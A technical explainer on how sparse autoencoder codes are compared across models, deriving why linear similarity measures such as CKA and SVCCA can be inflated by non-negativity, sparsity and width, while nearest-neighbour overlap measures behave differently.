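# Why linear similarity measures such as CKA and SVCCA are unreliable for comparing non-negative sparse features

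## Sparse features and the measures used to compare them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the internal activations of a larger model, such as a language model or an image encoder, from a few active features out of thousands. The larger model turns each input into a dense vector of a few hundred or a few thousand positive and negative numbers, most of which are hard to interpret individually. The SAE converts that vector into a much longer list of non-negative numbers, nearly all of them zero. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what trained networks compute, read the few non-zero entries as attributes of the input, such as a caption mentioning a dog or a picture containing snow.

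If two models each have an SAE, one can run the same thousand captions through both and check whether the two sets of features agree. The measures used for this often come from earlier work on dense activations and include centred kernel alignment (CKA), a bias-corrected version of CKA, and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). Another family of measures depends only on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours.

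The choice of measure matters even for dense activations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) conjectured in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives, data and modalities converge toward a shared statistical model of reality. They measured similarity by comparing nearest neighbours, partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend in their first attempts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that correcting for the models' width and depth largely removed the convergence measured by global measures such as CKA, while the agreement between neighbours remained.

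### How a top-k sparse autoencoder works

The top-k variant keeps a fixed number k of features for each input. Write x for the model's activation vector, with d entries, and m for the number of features, which is much larger than d. The encoder subtracts a bias vector b from x, multiplies the result by a matrix with m rows, and adds a further bias c:

p = W_e (x − b) + c

This gives m numbers of either sign, the pre-activations. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets every negative one to zero, and the top-k step keeps the k largest of what remains and sets the others to zero:

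z = TopK(ReLU(p))

*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026), which trains such networks on image embeddings, calls z the sparse code. With five features and k = 2, pre-activations of 1.4, −0.3, 0.2, 2.1 and −1.7 become 1.4, 0, 0.2, 2.1 and 0 after the rectifier, and the sparse code is 1.4, 0, 0, 2.1, 0. Finally the decoder rebuilds the activation vector as

x̂ = W_d z + b

and training adjusts the matrices and biases to make the squared error between x and x̂ small. Real SAEs are far larger than five features. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used 16,384 features and kept 32 of them for text models, 64 for models that handle both text and images, and 128 for image models. At most 0.8% of the entries in any code are then non-zero.

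Older SAEs used the rectifier without a top-k step and added a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero but also shrinks the rest. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) compared the two designs at 32,768 features and found that top-k gave the better trade-off between sparsity and faithful reconstruction.

The rectifier, not the top-k step, guarantees that codes have no negative entries. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) defines the top-k SAE without a rectifier and keeps the k highest pre-activations. With thousands of candidates and a small k, these will nearly always be positive, but the formula does not guarantee it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) ranks pre-activations by magnitude, so a large negative value could survive, and notes that a ReLU can be added to keep the activations positive.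 The pseudo-code of Bangachev and colleagues applies the rectifier before the selection, so their codes are non-negative by construction.

### Codes and dictionary vectors

An SAE's sparse codes and dictionary vectors can both be compared across models, and they are easy to confuse. An input's sparse code z lists how strongly each feature fires on that input. A feature's dictionary vector is its column of W_d, the direction in the model's activation space that the feature writes to. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes reconstruction as selecting k vectors from the dictionary and taking their weighted sum. The weights are the non-zero entries of the code.

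Codes and dictionaries contain different kinds of numbers. The codes for n inputs form a table of n rows and m columns, whose entries are non-negative and almost all zero. The dictionary is a table of m vectors with d entries each. These vectors are dense, and their entries can be positive or negative, like those of the activations they help to reconstruct. A CKA score between two dictionaries therefore involves no non-negative data, so the difficulty discussed here concerns the codes.

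Codes can also be compared between models of different widths, because each row of a code table corresponds to an input and both models can be given the same inputs. Dictionary vectors from such models have different lengths and belong to unrelated spaces, so a direct cosine between them is undefined or meaningless.

The order of the columns, however, is an arbitrary result of training. Feature 17 in one SAE has no connection with feature 17 in another, because swapping two features in the encoder and their columns in the decoder leaves the reconstruction exactly the same. Bangachev and colleagues therefore treat sparse features as defined only up to a permutation. Comparing individual columns requires matching the features first, for instance by searching for the one-to-one pairing that maximizes the total overlap between the two code tables.

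The scale of a feature's activations is also ambiguous, though this is a smaller problem. In a plain ReLU autoencoder, doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder column leaves the output unchanged. *Beyond the Hard Budget* removes this freedom by holding every decoder column at unit length, which it describes as standard practice. This convention matters for any measure that depends on activation size.

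### From features to similarities between inputs

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed a method that doesn't require matching features. It measures the similarity between every pair of inputs within each representation, then compares the two resulting tables. Both tables have one row and one column per input, so they line up without any knowledge of which feature corresponds to which.

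Let X be the code table of one SAE. Its Gram matrix K holds the inner product of every pair of inputs:

K = X Xᵀ, or entry by entry, K_ij = ⟨x_i, x_j⟩

Here is a small case, with four inputs, three features and at most two features active per input.

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Inputs A and B share feature 1, so their inner product is 3 × 1 = 3. Inputs B and C share feature 2, which gives 2 × 2 = 4. Input D shares nothing with any of the others. The Gram matrix is:

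| K | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

No entry is negative, and none could be, since the codes contain no negative numbers.

Centring subtracts each feature's mean over the inputs. In matrix form it uses H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones, and the centred Gram matrix is

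K̄ = H K H

Each feature in the example has a mean of 1. After subtraction, A becomes (2, −1, −1), B becomes (0, 1, −1), C becomes (−1, 1, −1) and D becomes (−1, −1, 3). Their inner products are:

| K̄ | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| C | −2 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| D | −4 | −4 | −3 | 11 |

Every row now sums to zero, and some entries are negative. The entry for A and B is 0 even though they share a feature, while pairs with no shared feature have negative entries. Centring does not change the distances between inputs. The squared distance between two inputs is K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij, which for A and B is 9 + 5 − 6 = 8 before centring and 6 + 2 − 0 = 8 after it.

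### CKA and its unbiased version

Let L be the Gram matrix of another representation Y on the same inputs. Linear CKA multiplies the two centred Gram matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and normalises:

CKA(X, Y) = Σ_ij K̄_ij L̄_ij / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

where ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, if one thinks of each table as a single long vector.

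Kornblith and colleagues point out that the numerator also equals ‖YᵀX‖², with X and Y centred. This is the squared inner product of every feature in one set with every feature in the other, summed over all pairs. CKA therefore needs no matching between features, and large activations count for a lot. In the example, the squared entries of K̄ add up to 268, and 203 of that comes from the row and column of D, the one input with an activation of 4.

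The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each input's similarity to itself, which is always positive and carries no information about how inputs relate to one another. Two unrelated representations both have large diagonals, and this alone produces some apparent agreement in a finite sample. Unbiased CKA uses an estimator that leaves the diagonal out. Write K° and L° for the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. Then, in the form that Gröger and colleagues give,

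U(K, L) = [ tr(K°L°) + (1ᵀK°1)(1ᵀL°1) / ((n−1)(n−2)) − 2 · 1ᵀK°L°1 / (n−2) ] / (n(n−3))

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix. The term tr(K°L°) adds up the products of matching off-diagonal entries, and the other two terms do the work of centring. Unbiased CKA is U(K, L) divided by the square root of U(K, K) · U(L, L). Unrelated data score about zero, and small negative values are possible.

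### SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the features in each of two representations such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. Because the weights can take any values, CCA gives the same correlations after any invertible linear change of the features.

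This invariance alone would make CCA unusable for comparing sparse codes. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure with this invariance cannot distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. On a sample of 1,000 inputs, an SAE with 16,384 features has more than enough features to reach that rank, and CCA would then give a perfect score to any two such code tables.

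SVCCA cuts each representation down first. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, keep just enough of the highest-variance directions to account for 99% of the variance, on the grounds that the rest are mostly noise, and average the canonical correlations ρ between what is left:

SVCCA(X, Y) = (ρ_1 + … + ρ_r) / r

where r is the smaller of the two numbers of directions kept. Other researchers fix the number of directions instead. Bangachev and colleagues report SVCCA at 10 and at 100 directions. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, keep ten and average the squared correlations. Scores under these conventions are not interchangeable, so an SVCCA value without its cut says rather little.

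Kang and colleagues also write CKA and CCA in common terms, which makes the difference between them plain. Let u_i and w_a be the eigenvectors of the two centred Gram matrices (patterns over the inputs, one for each direction of variance), and λ_i and μ_a the matching eigenvalues, which give the amount of variance. Then

CKA = Σ_i Σ_a λ_i μ_a ⟨u_i, w_a⟩² / ( √(Σ_i λ_i²) · √(Σ_a μ_a²) )

The squared version of SVCCA sums the same overlaps ⟨u_i, w_a⟩² over the directions kept and divides by their number. Unlike CKA, it does not weight the overlaps by eigenvalues. So a few high-variance directions can dominate CKA, whereas SVCCA counts all the kept directions equally and ignores the rest.

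### Neighbour overlap and neighbour edit distance

Neighbour overlap, also called mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap, starts from a list of each input's k nearest neighbours in each representation. (This k is a number of neighbours and has nothing to do with the k of the top-k SAE.) Writing N_X(i) and N_Y(i) for the two sets of neighbours of input i, the score is the average share of neighbours that the sets have in common:

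overlap(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ_i |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Huh and colleagues used k = 10 with about a thousand inputs, and many later studies followed them. A score of 1 means every input has the same k neighbours in both representations. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score also rises to 1 trivially as k approaches the sample size, because every other input then becomes a neighbour.

In the worked example, the squared distances are 1 between B and C, 8 between A and B, 13 between A and C, 20 between C and D, 21 between B and D, and 25 between A and D. A's nearest neighbour is therefore B, D's is C, and B and C are each other's nearest neighbours.

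That last result is somewhat suspect, because D shares no feature with C or anything else. C is nearest only because its code is the shortest vector. Many studies first scale every vector to unit length, which makes Euclidean distance and cosine similarity give the same neighbours. Here, A, B and C would then be equally far from D, and an arbitrary rule would have to pick one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes a fixed tie-breaking rule in its definition of the neighbour set.

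Neighbour overlap ignores the order of neighbours within the set. Neighbour edit distance takes it into account: it counts the fewest edits that turn one input's ordered list of k neighbours into the corresponding list from the other representation, averages over the inputs, and divides by the largest possible count:

edit(X, Y) = (1/n) Σ_i ed(R_X(i), R_Y(i)) / ed_max

Here R_X(i) is the ordered list and ed is the number of edits. If an edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one entry, ed_max is k. Since this is a distance, a higher value means less agreement.

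These measures can disagree even when only one number in the example changes. Suppose another SAE produces the same codes, except that feature 3 fires on D with strength 8 instead of 4. All three distances from D grow, but the order of the six distances does not change, so neighbour overlap is 1 and edit distance is 0 for every k. Linear CKA between the two code tables, however, is 0.95. Shi and colleagues note more generally that changing distances while keeping their order leaves every neighbour set unchanged but can still lower CKA.

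When the strength is 1, each input keeps its nearest neighbour, so the overlap at k = 1 is still perfect, but CKA falls to 0.78. The edit distance at k = 3 rises from 0 to 0.5 because D has moved ahead of another input in the neighbour lists of A, B and C. Neighbour overlap at k = 3 is always 1 here, because there are only three other inputs.

### What leaves each measure unchanged

The table below shows how changing one of the two representations affects each score. The entries for rotation, scaling and linear maps under CKA and SVCCA come from Kornblith and colleagues; the others follow from the definitions.

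| Change to one representation | Linear and unbiased CKA | SVCCA | Neighbour overlap and edit distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering or rotating the features | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiplying all activations by one positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Adding the same vector to every input | No effect | No effect | No effect with Euclidean distance; can matter with cosine similarity |
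| Rescaling single features, or any other invertible linear map | Can matter | No effect only if the cut keeps the same directions | Can matter |
| Changing distances but not their order | Can matter | Can matter | No effect |

Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should change when single features are rescaled. Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that is unchanged by any affine transformation, so that they could compare layers and architectures with no natural alignment. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether this is desirable, because batch normalisation, a routine step in many networks, applies such a transformation and changes how the network behaves.

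As the row on rotation shows, rotating a table of sparse codes changes none of the scores, even though it makes the codes dense and gives them entries of both signs. The measures therefore don't depend directly on signs or zeros, so non-negativity and sparsity can distort a score only through the inner products and distances between inputs.

### Cardinal and ordinal measures, and the claim about them

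Bangachev and colleagues sort the measures into two groups. Cardinal measures, such as CKA, unbiased CKA and SVCCA, use the sizes of the similarities between inputs. Ordinal measures, such as neighbour overlap and neighbour edit distance, use only the order of those similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, stressing that neighbour overlap depends on which inputs are neighbours and does not require their distances to agree. Huh and colleagues use "ordinal" differently, for measures that take the ordering of distances into account. They apply the term to CKA but not to neighbour overlap, which treats the neighbours a, b, c and c, a, b as the same.

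Whether a measure is cardinal or ordinal also does not determine whether it is global or local. CKA is cardinal, and it is global because it counts every pair of inputs, including unrelated ones. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, is ordinal and global when it correlates the ranks of all pairwise distances. Huh and colleagues define a version of CKA restricted to shared neighbours, which is cardinal and local. A difference between CKA and neighbour overlap on the same data could therefore come from CKA's use of magnitudes, its inclusion of distant pairs, or both.

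In a May 2026 study of thirty representations, Bangachev and colleagues plotted CKA, unbiased CKA and SVCCA for sparse features but declined to interpret those plots. They argued that training makes the features non-negative and sparse, "both of which induce a strong geometric bias" (all the codes lie in the same orthant, the region where no coordinate is negative), and that ordinal measures don't have this problem. They made this argument in a few sentences and did not test it separately.

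## Theory: what non-negative values do to similarities

Bangachev and colleagues attribute the bias to non-negativity and sparsity. They explain only the role of non-negativity, noting that all codes lie in the same orthant.

In two dimensions, an orthant is a quarter of the plane, so two vectors in it are at most 90 degrees apart. The same limit holds in 16,384 dimensions, because the inner product of two non-negative vectors is a sum of non-negative terms. If the codes within each of two models all resemble each other somewhat, both Gram matrices are full of positive numbers and may look alike even when the models have nothing in common.

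This argument is right for some measures and some data. The calculations below, which test it, follow from the definitions of the measures and are not findings of Bangachev and colleagues.

### Dense non-negative data

Fill a vector with D independent draws from a standard normal distribution and set the negative ones to zero. Each entry of this rectified Gaussian vector has a mean of 1/√(2π), or 0.40, and a mean square of 1/2. For two independent vectors of this kind, the expected product at each coordinate is 1/(2π). Dividing by the mean square gives an expected cosine of about

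(1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

Without the rectifier, the expected cosine is 0.

This is a special case of a known formula. Suppose two inputs have cosine ρ and pass through a very wide layer of random Gaussian weights followed by a rectifier. The cosine between the outputs is then

κ(ρ) = [ √(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ) ρ ] / π

The formula comes from Cho and Saul's arc-cosine kernel, which *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) gives in unnormalised form. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) identifies the normalised kernel with the cosine between the layer's outputs. Inputs pointing in opposite directions produce perpendicular outputs. An input cosine of −0.5 becomes 0.11, and 0.5 becomes 0.61. *Can LLMs Reason Over Non-Text Modalities in a Training-Free Manner?* (2025) calls this "angle inflation" and attributes it to the rectifier pushing vectors into the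 positive orthant.

Now compare two unrelated sets of such vectors by uncentred alignment, which is CKA without the centring step. Leave out the diagonals of the Gram matrices, so that only similarities between different inputs count. If those similarities have mean m and variance v in both sets, the alignment is about

m² / (m² + v)

For signed Gaussian vectors, m and the alignment are both 0. For rectified Gaussian vectors, m is 1/π and v is about 0.9/D, which gives an alignment of 0.92 with 100 features and 0.99 with 1,000, so two sets of pure noise look nearly identical. The orthant argument is therefore correct for uncentred alignment of dense data.

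Dense activations in trained networks also have a large shared offset, which anyone comparing them has to deal with. *Mind the Gap* (2022) took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained models and found average cosines of 0.56, 0.47 and 0.51 between embeddings from the same model. Every cosine was positive. In a ResNet (an image network) with random weights, the average was 0.99.

### Centring removes a shared offset

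CKA subtracts each feature's mean, which corrects for the positive expected inner product between independent non-negative vectors. For rectified standard Gaussians, subtracting the mean of 0.40 from every entry brings that expected inner product back to 0.

If the lowest entry in a table of signed activations is −4, adding 4 to every entry moves all the inputs into the non-negative orthant. This does not change the CKA, unbiased CKA or SVCCA scores, because adding the same vector to every input has no effect on them. So for any distribution, lying in the same orthant cannot by itself bias these measures.

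The argument does assume that nobody rescales the vectors to unit length after the shift, since cosines depend on where the origin is.

*Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) made centring part of the definition of alignment, which it used to choose similarity functions, or kernels, for classifiers. Its example has two groups of points, at −1 and +1, with each point's position as its label. The kernel multiplies the positions of two points and adds 1. It separates the groups perfectly, but when the groups are the same size, its uncentred alignment with the labels is only 0.71, while its centred alignment is 1.

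Here the offset lowers the score, because the label similarities average zero and so have no matching offset. When both sets have an offset, as two sets of non-negative codes do, it inflates alignment. Cortes and colleagues also measured the correlation between alignment and a kernel's accuracy on five datasets. It was at least 0.94 on all five with centring, but ranged from −0.45 to 0.99 without it.

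Bangachev and colleagues subtracted the mean from each dense representation and rescaled the vectors to unit length, and agreement rose for nearly all pairs of models and measures. CKA already subtracts the mean, so its gain must have come from the rescaling, which puts every input at the same distance from the mean.

Some effect of the rectifier does survive centring. *Scaling Neural Tangent Kernels via Sketching and Random Features* (2021) expands κ as a power series, which begins

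κ(ρ) = 1/π + ρ/2 + ρ²/(2π) + …

Centring removes the constant 1/π, and CKA's normalisation removes the factor 1/2, but the curvature remains. It is about 3% of the linear term for a pair of inputs with ρ = 0.1, and it grows for pairs that are more alike.

κ always rises with ρ, so the similarities keep their order but change in size. Shi and colleagues call such a distortion a monotone link. They show that when disagreements are small, CKA falls below 1 by roughly the sum of two terms, one due to the link and one due to genuine noise.

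### The offset in sparse codes is small

The offset to remove shrinks as codes get sparser. Suppose exactly k of D features fire on each input, all with the same strength, and every feature fires equally often. A feature that is active on one input is then active on another with probability k/D, so the mean cosine between inputs is k/D. With k = 64 and D = 16,384, this is 0.004, compared with 0.32 for rectified Gaussians.

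Real features differ in strength, which lowers the mean cosine further, and in firing rate, which raises it. Bangachev and colleagues removed features that fired on more than 10% of inputs. A feature's squared mean is at most its firing rate times its mean square, so after this filtering the average inner product between two codes cannot exceed 10% of their average squared length.

A small offset can still matter if the variation around it is small too. In the evenly firing case, two inputs share λ = k²/D features on average, and the variance of that number is also about λ. The uncentred alignment of two unrelated sets is then

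λ² / (λ² + λ) = λ / (1 + λ)

With 16,384 features, this gives 0.06 for k = 32, 0.20 for k = 64 and 0.50 for k = 128, the three settings that Bangachev and colleagues used. Without centring, unrelated codes from two image models would score 0.50 with k = 128, even though their mean cosine is below 0.01. With centring, the expected value is zero in all three cases if the diagonal is excluded.

Sparsity reduces the problem caused by non-negative vectors sharing an orthant, and CKA's centring step solves it. The shared orthant therefore does not establish a bias in CKA.

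### What centring leaves in place

Centring subtracts the same vector from every input, so it cannot remove an offset whose size varies between inputs. Suppose some captions activate all the features more strongly than others do, in both models. Let each code be s·r, where s is the input's overall strength and r is a pattern that is unrelated between the models. The strength s is the same in both models and has mean 1 and standard deviation c.

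If r is signed and averages zero, CKA is 0 in the limit of many inputs. If r is non-negative, every feature in one set rises and falls slightly with every feature in the other. When all features have the same mean μ, the covariance between any two features is c²μ². CKA's numerator is the sum of the squared covariances over all pairs with one feature from each set, which is about 268 million pairs when each set has 16,384 features.

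For rectified Gaussians whose strengths vary by only 20% (c = 0.2), CKA is 0.84. SVCCA with ten directions is about 0.10, because the direction of overall strength matches almost perfectly and the other nine do not match at all. In this case, non-negativity produces a large bias in CKA, and centring does not help.

For evenly firing sparse codes the same calculation gives

CKA ≈ λc⁴ / (λc⁴ + (1 + c²)²)

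which is 0.0004 for k = 64 and c = 0.2. The table compares the three kinds of data.

| Two unrelated sets, 16,384 features each | Mean cosine | Uncentred alignment, diagonal left out | CKA when only overall strength is shared (c = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rectified Gaussian | 0.32 | 0.999 | 0.84 |
| Sparse, k = 64, even firing | 0.004 | 0.20 | 0.0004 |

CKA for sparse codes rises to roughly 0.2 if all the active features fire at the 10% limit, so that two inputs share 6.4 of them on average, and strengths vary by 50%. These firing rates are close to the worst case, and scaling each code to unit length would remove most of the effect. Even so, it's worth checking how much the total activation varies between inputs before trusting a CKA score on raw codes.

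Centring also leaves each feature's variance unchanged, and for non-negative features the variance depends on the firing rate. An on-off feature that fires with probability p has variance p(1 − p). A feature that fires on 10% of inputs therefore has about nine times the variance of one that fires on 1%, and has more influence on CKA.

The similarities between inputs also remain skewed. With k = 64 and even firing, about 78% of pairs share no feature, 19% share one, and fewer than 3% share two or more. Centring subtracts 0.25 from each count, which leaves most entries of the centred Gram matrix slightly negative and a few large. The pairs that share two or more features account for 37% of the sum of squares outside the diagonal. A small share of the pairs therefore has a large influence on the score, though this doesn't raise or lower the score of unrelated sets.

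### A floor on negative correlation

The orthant argument is about codes that cannot oppose each other. Something similar holds for features after centring. Take two on-off features that each fire with probability p and never fire together. Their product is always 0, so their covariance is −p². Each has variance p(1 − p), and their correlation is

−p² / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

If two binary features each fire with probability p, where p is at most 1/2, their correlation is lowest when they never fire together, as Huber and Marić (2017) note in *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes*. This minimum is −1 at p = 0.5, −0.11 at p = 0.1 and only −0.01 at p = 0.01, so two rare features that never fire together look almost independent. The minimum is even closer to zero if the features vary in strength when they fire.

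Skew, not non-negativity, is what keeps the correlation from reaching −1. Two fair coin tosses scored as 0 or 1 are never negative, yet their correlation is −1 if they always land on opposite sides. *Generalised Covariances and Correlations* (2023) proves that two variables can reach correlations of both 1 and −1 only if their distributions are symmetric and have the same shape up to shift and scale.

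Carpena, Bernaola-Galván and colleagues (2019), in *Transforming Gaussian correlations*, calculated the lowest possible Pearson correlation for several skewed distributions. It is about −0.64 for exponential variables and gets closer to zero as the tail gets longer. For rectified Gaussians, the derivation above gives −1/(π − 1), or −0.47. For lognormal variables with a shape parameter of 2, Carpena and colleagues' formula gives −0.018, even when the two variables are in exactly opposite order. Rank correlations such as Spearman's would still be −1, because they depend only on the order of the values.

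Unequal firing rates also limit how high a positive correlation can be. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a study of weather extremes, proves both limits for on-off variables. Suppose one feature fires on dogs, which appear in 10% of pictures, and another fires only on terriers, which appear in 0.1%. Every terrier is a dog, but the features' correlation is only 0.09.

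The floor matters for CKA mainly because CKA squares covariances. At p = 0.01, a pair of features that never fires together adds about one ten-thousandth as much to the numerator as a pair that always does. CKA on sparse codes therefore measures almost only which features fire together across the two models. It loses nearly all information about which features exclude each other, though this loss does not inflate the score.

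The same lower bound applies to similarities between inputs. If all features fire equally often and each input activates k of the D features, two inputs that share no active features have a cosine of −(k/D) / (1 − k/D) after centring. This is about −0.004 for k = 64 and D ≈ 16,000. Centring therefore removes the offset, but the codes of two inputs still can't point in opposite directions.

How much this matters depends on the dense data used for comparison. Random signed vectors with 1,000 entries typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so they are rarely strongly opposed either. The difference is larger when a model places two kinds of input, such as formal and casual text, at opposite ends of one axis. An SAE needs two features to represent such an axis because its activations cannot be negative. If each feature fires on a different 1% of inputs, their correlation is about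 −0.01.

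## Theory: what sparsity does to CKA, unbiased CKA and SVCCA

Most pairs of inputs activate different features of an SAE, so their codes are nearly perpendicular. The Gram matrix of such codes has large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere. This holds for any SAE with thousands of features, so the Gram matrices of two unrelated SAEs are similar. Linear CKA includes the diagonal and can therefore give a high score to codes that have nothing in common.

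Unbiased CKA helps with this problem by leaving out the diagonal. Centring does not help, because the problem is not an offset. But unbiased CKA still gives common features far more weight than rare ones, and SVCCA ignores most features. The derivations below use only the definitions of the measures, except where a source is named.

### The chance level of CKA

Suppose again that exactly 64 of 16,384 features fire on each input in a sample of 1,000, all with strength 1 and equally often. After centring, each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is about 64. Each off-diagonal entry is the number of features that two inputs share, minus the average of 0.25, so it has a mean of zero and a variance of about 0.25.

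The squared diagonal entries add up to 1,000 × 64², or 4.1 million. There are about a million off-diagonal entries, but their squares add up to only 0.25 million. Now take a second SAE of the same kind with unrelated features. When CKA multiplies the two matrices, the diagonal products again add up to 4.1 million, while the off-diagonal products cancel on average. The score is about

4.1 / (4.1 + 0.25) = 0.94

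For n inputs and D features, of which k fire on each input, the same steps give

CKA ≈ n k² / (n k² + n² k²/D) = 1 / (1 + n/D)

This is the chance level of CKA for evenly firing codes. With 16,384 features, it is 0.94 for 1,000 inputs, 0.62 for 10,000 and 0.14 for 100,000. Bangachev and colleagues averaged their scores over ten random samples of 1,000 inputs each. Averaging makes a score steadier but doesn't lower the chance level. A single sample of 10,000 inputs would have lowered it.

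The formula no longer contains k, the number of active features. Two sets of dense, signed Gaussian vectors with 16,384 features of equal variance have the same chance level as the sparse codes. So the chance level depends on how many directions the data vary in relative to the number of inputs, and not strictly on sparsity. An SAE greatly increases the number of directions.

The dense representations in the study by Bangachev and colleagues have between 512 and 3,072 entries. Even if their variance were spread evenly over those entries, which is unlikely, their chance level at 1,000 inputs would be between 0.34 and 0.75. Moving from dense activations to sparse codes can therefore raise CKA without improving agreement. Bangachev and colleagues plotted the sparse score minus the dense score and rightly drew no conclusions from it for ordinary CKA.

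### Uneven firing lowers the chance level

Real features do not all fire equally often. To handle this, the formula needs the effective dimension of a representation, which measures how many directions its variance is spread over. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, the effective dimension is

d = (tr Σ)² / tr(Σ²)

For independent features with variances v_j, this is (Σ v_j)² / Σ v_j². It equals D when all D variances are the same and approaches 1 when a single feature has nearly all the variance.

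Statisticians have long known linear CKA under another name, the RV coefficient. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, calculated its average when one data set is rotated at random relative to the other:

average CKA = √(ν₁ν₂) / (n − 1)

Here ν₁ and ν₂ are the effective dimensions of the two samples. These are smaller than the true ones, because n inputs cannot vary in more than n − 1 directions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found that the reciprocals approximately add up, as they do for electrical resistors in parallel. When all the features are available, as they are in an SAE, the relation is

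1/ν ≈ 1/n + 1/d

It assumes many inputs, a large effective dimension and codes of about the same length. Putting it into Bavaud's formula gives the chance level for two representations with true effective dimensions d₁ and d₂:

CKA ≈ 1 / √( (1 + n/d₁)(1 + n/d₂) )

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* quotes an approximation by Smilde and colleagues for random matrices that has almost the same form. It uses n + 1 in place of n and the plain number of features in place of d. For 20 inputs and 100 features in each set, a size that Smilde and colleagues simulated, both versions give 0.83.

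Uneven firing lowers d because a few common features can then account for a large share of the variance. The table shows three sets of 16,384 independent on-off features, each with an average of 64 active per input.

| Firing rates | Effective dimension | Chance level, 1,000 inputs | Chance level, 100,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All equal | 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.14 |
| 100 features at 10%, the rest at 0.33% | 4,000 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
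| Inversely proportional to the feature's rank, at most 10% | 2,100 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

In the second row, fewer than 1% of the features cut the effective dimension by three quarters. Features that tend to fire together lower it further because they vary along a common direction. The value of 0.94 is therefore close to an upper limit for SAEs of this size, and real SAEs will be below it by an amount that depends on their features.

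Bangachev and colleagues reasonably doubt that results about matrices with independent entries, such as those in the table, carry over to trained models, whose representations are highly structured. Bavaud's formula, however, doesn't depend on independence. *Tests of independence and Beyond* (Josse and Holmes, 2013) gives the same expression for the average over all ways of re-pairing the inputs of one data set with those of the other, for any two data sets. Structure affects this average only through the two effective dimensions, so we can compute the chance level for a given pair of code tables from their Gram matrices.

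### Wide representations that are partly similar

Gröger and colleagues derived the effect of width from the features instead of the inputs. They considered independent data sets with d_x and d_y uncorrelated features of unit variance. Any feature in one set has a small sample covariance with any feature in the other, purely by luck, and the expected square of this covariance is 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares over all pairs, which gives

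d_x d_y / (n − 1)

The chance covariance between any single pair of features is negligible, but wide representations have so many pairs that the total matters. After normalisation, Gröger and colleagues obtain a chance level that grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of inputs. This agrees with 1/(1 + n/d) when n is much larger than d. With 16,384 features and 1,000 inputs, d/n is about 16, but CKA cannot exceed 1. At that width, chance covariances also inflate the two terms in the denominator, so the score levels off just below 1.

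They also proved that width inflates the score of representations that really are related. In their construction, each input's vector in one model is a mixture of a shared random vector u and a private random vector v:

x = √ρ u + √(1 − ρ) v

The other model mixes the same u with its own private vector. The true CKA, measured with unlimited inputs, is ρ². But if the number of inputs is fixed and the width grows, the measured CKA tends to 1 for every ρ between 0 and 1, because the vectors of different inputs become nearly perpendicular and both Gram matrices approach a multiple of the identity.

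How far this goes at a finite width follows from adding the chance covariances to the true ones. If the true value is s and both sets have effective dimension d, the measured value is about

(s + d/n) / (1 + d/n)

For evenly firing codes with 16,384 features and 1,000 inputs, a true value of 0 becomes 0.94, 0.25 becomes 0.96 and 1 stays at 1, so all possible similarities fall in the top 6% of the scale.

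Bavaud also gives the variance of CKA for unrelated data, and in this case the standard deviation is only about 0.0001. The increase from 0.94 to 0.96 is well over a hundred standard deviations, so one can still detect a relationship with great confidence. However, the raw score doesn't show how strong the relationship is. Comparing it with scores for shuffled inputs, as in Gröger and colleagues' permutation calibration, provides the missing baseline.

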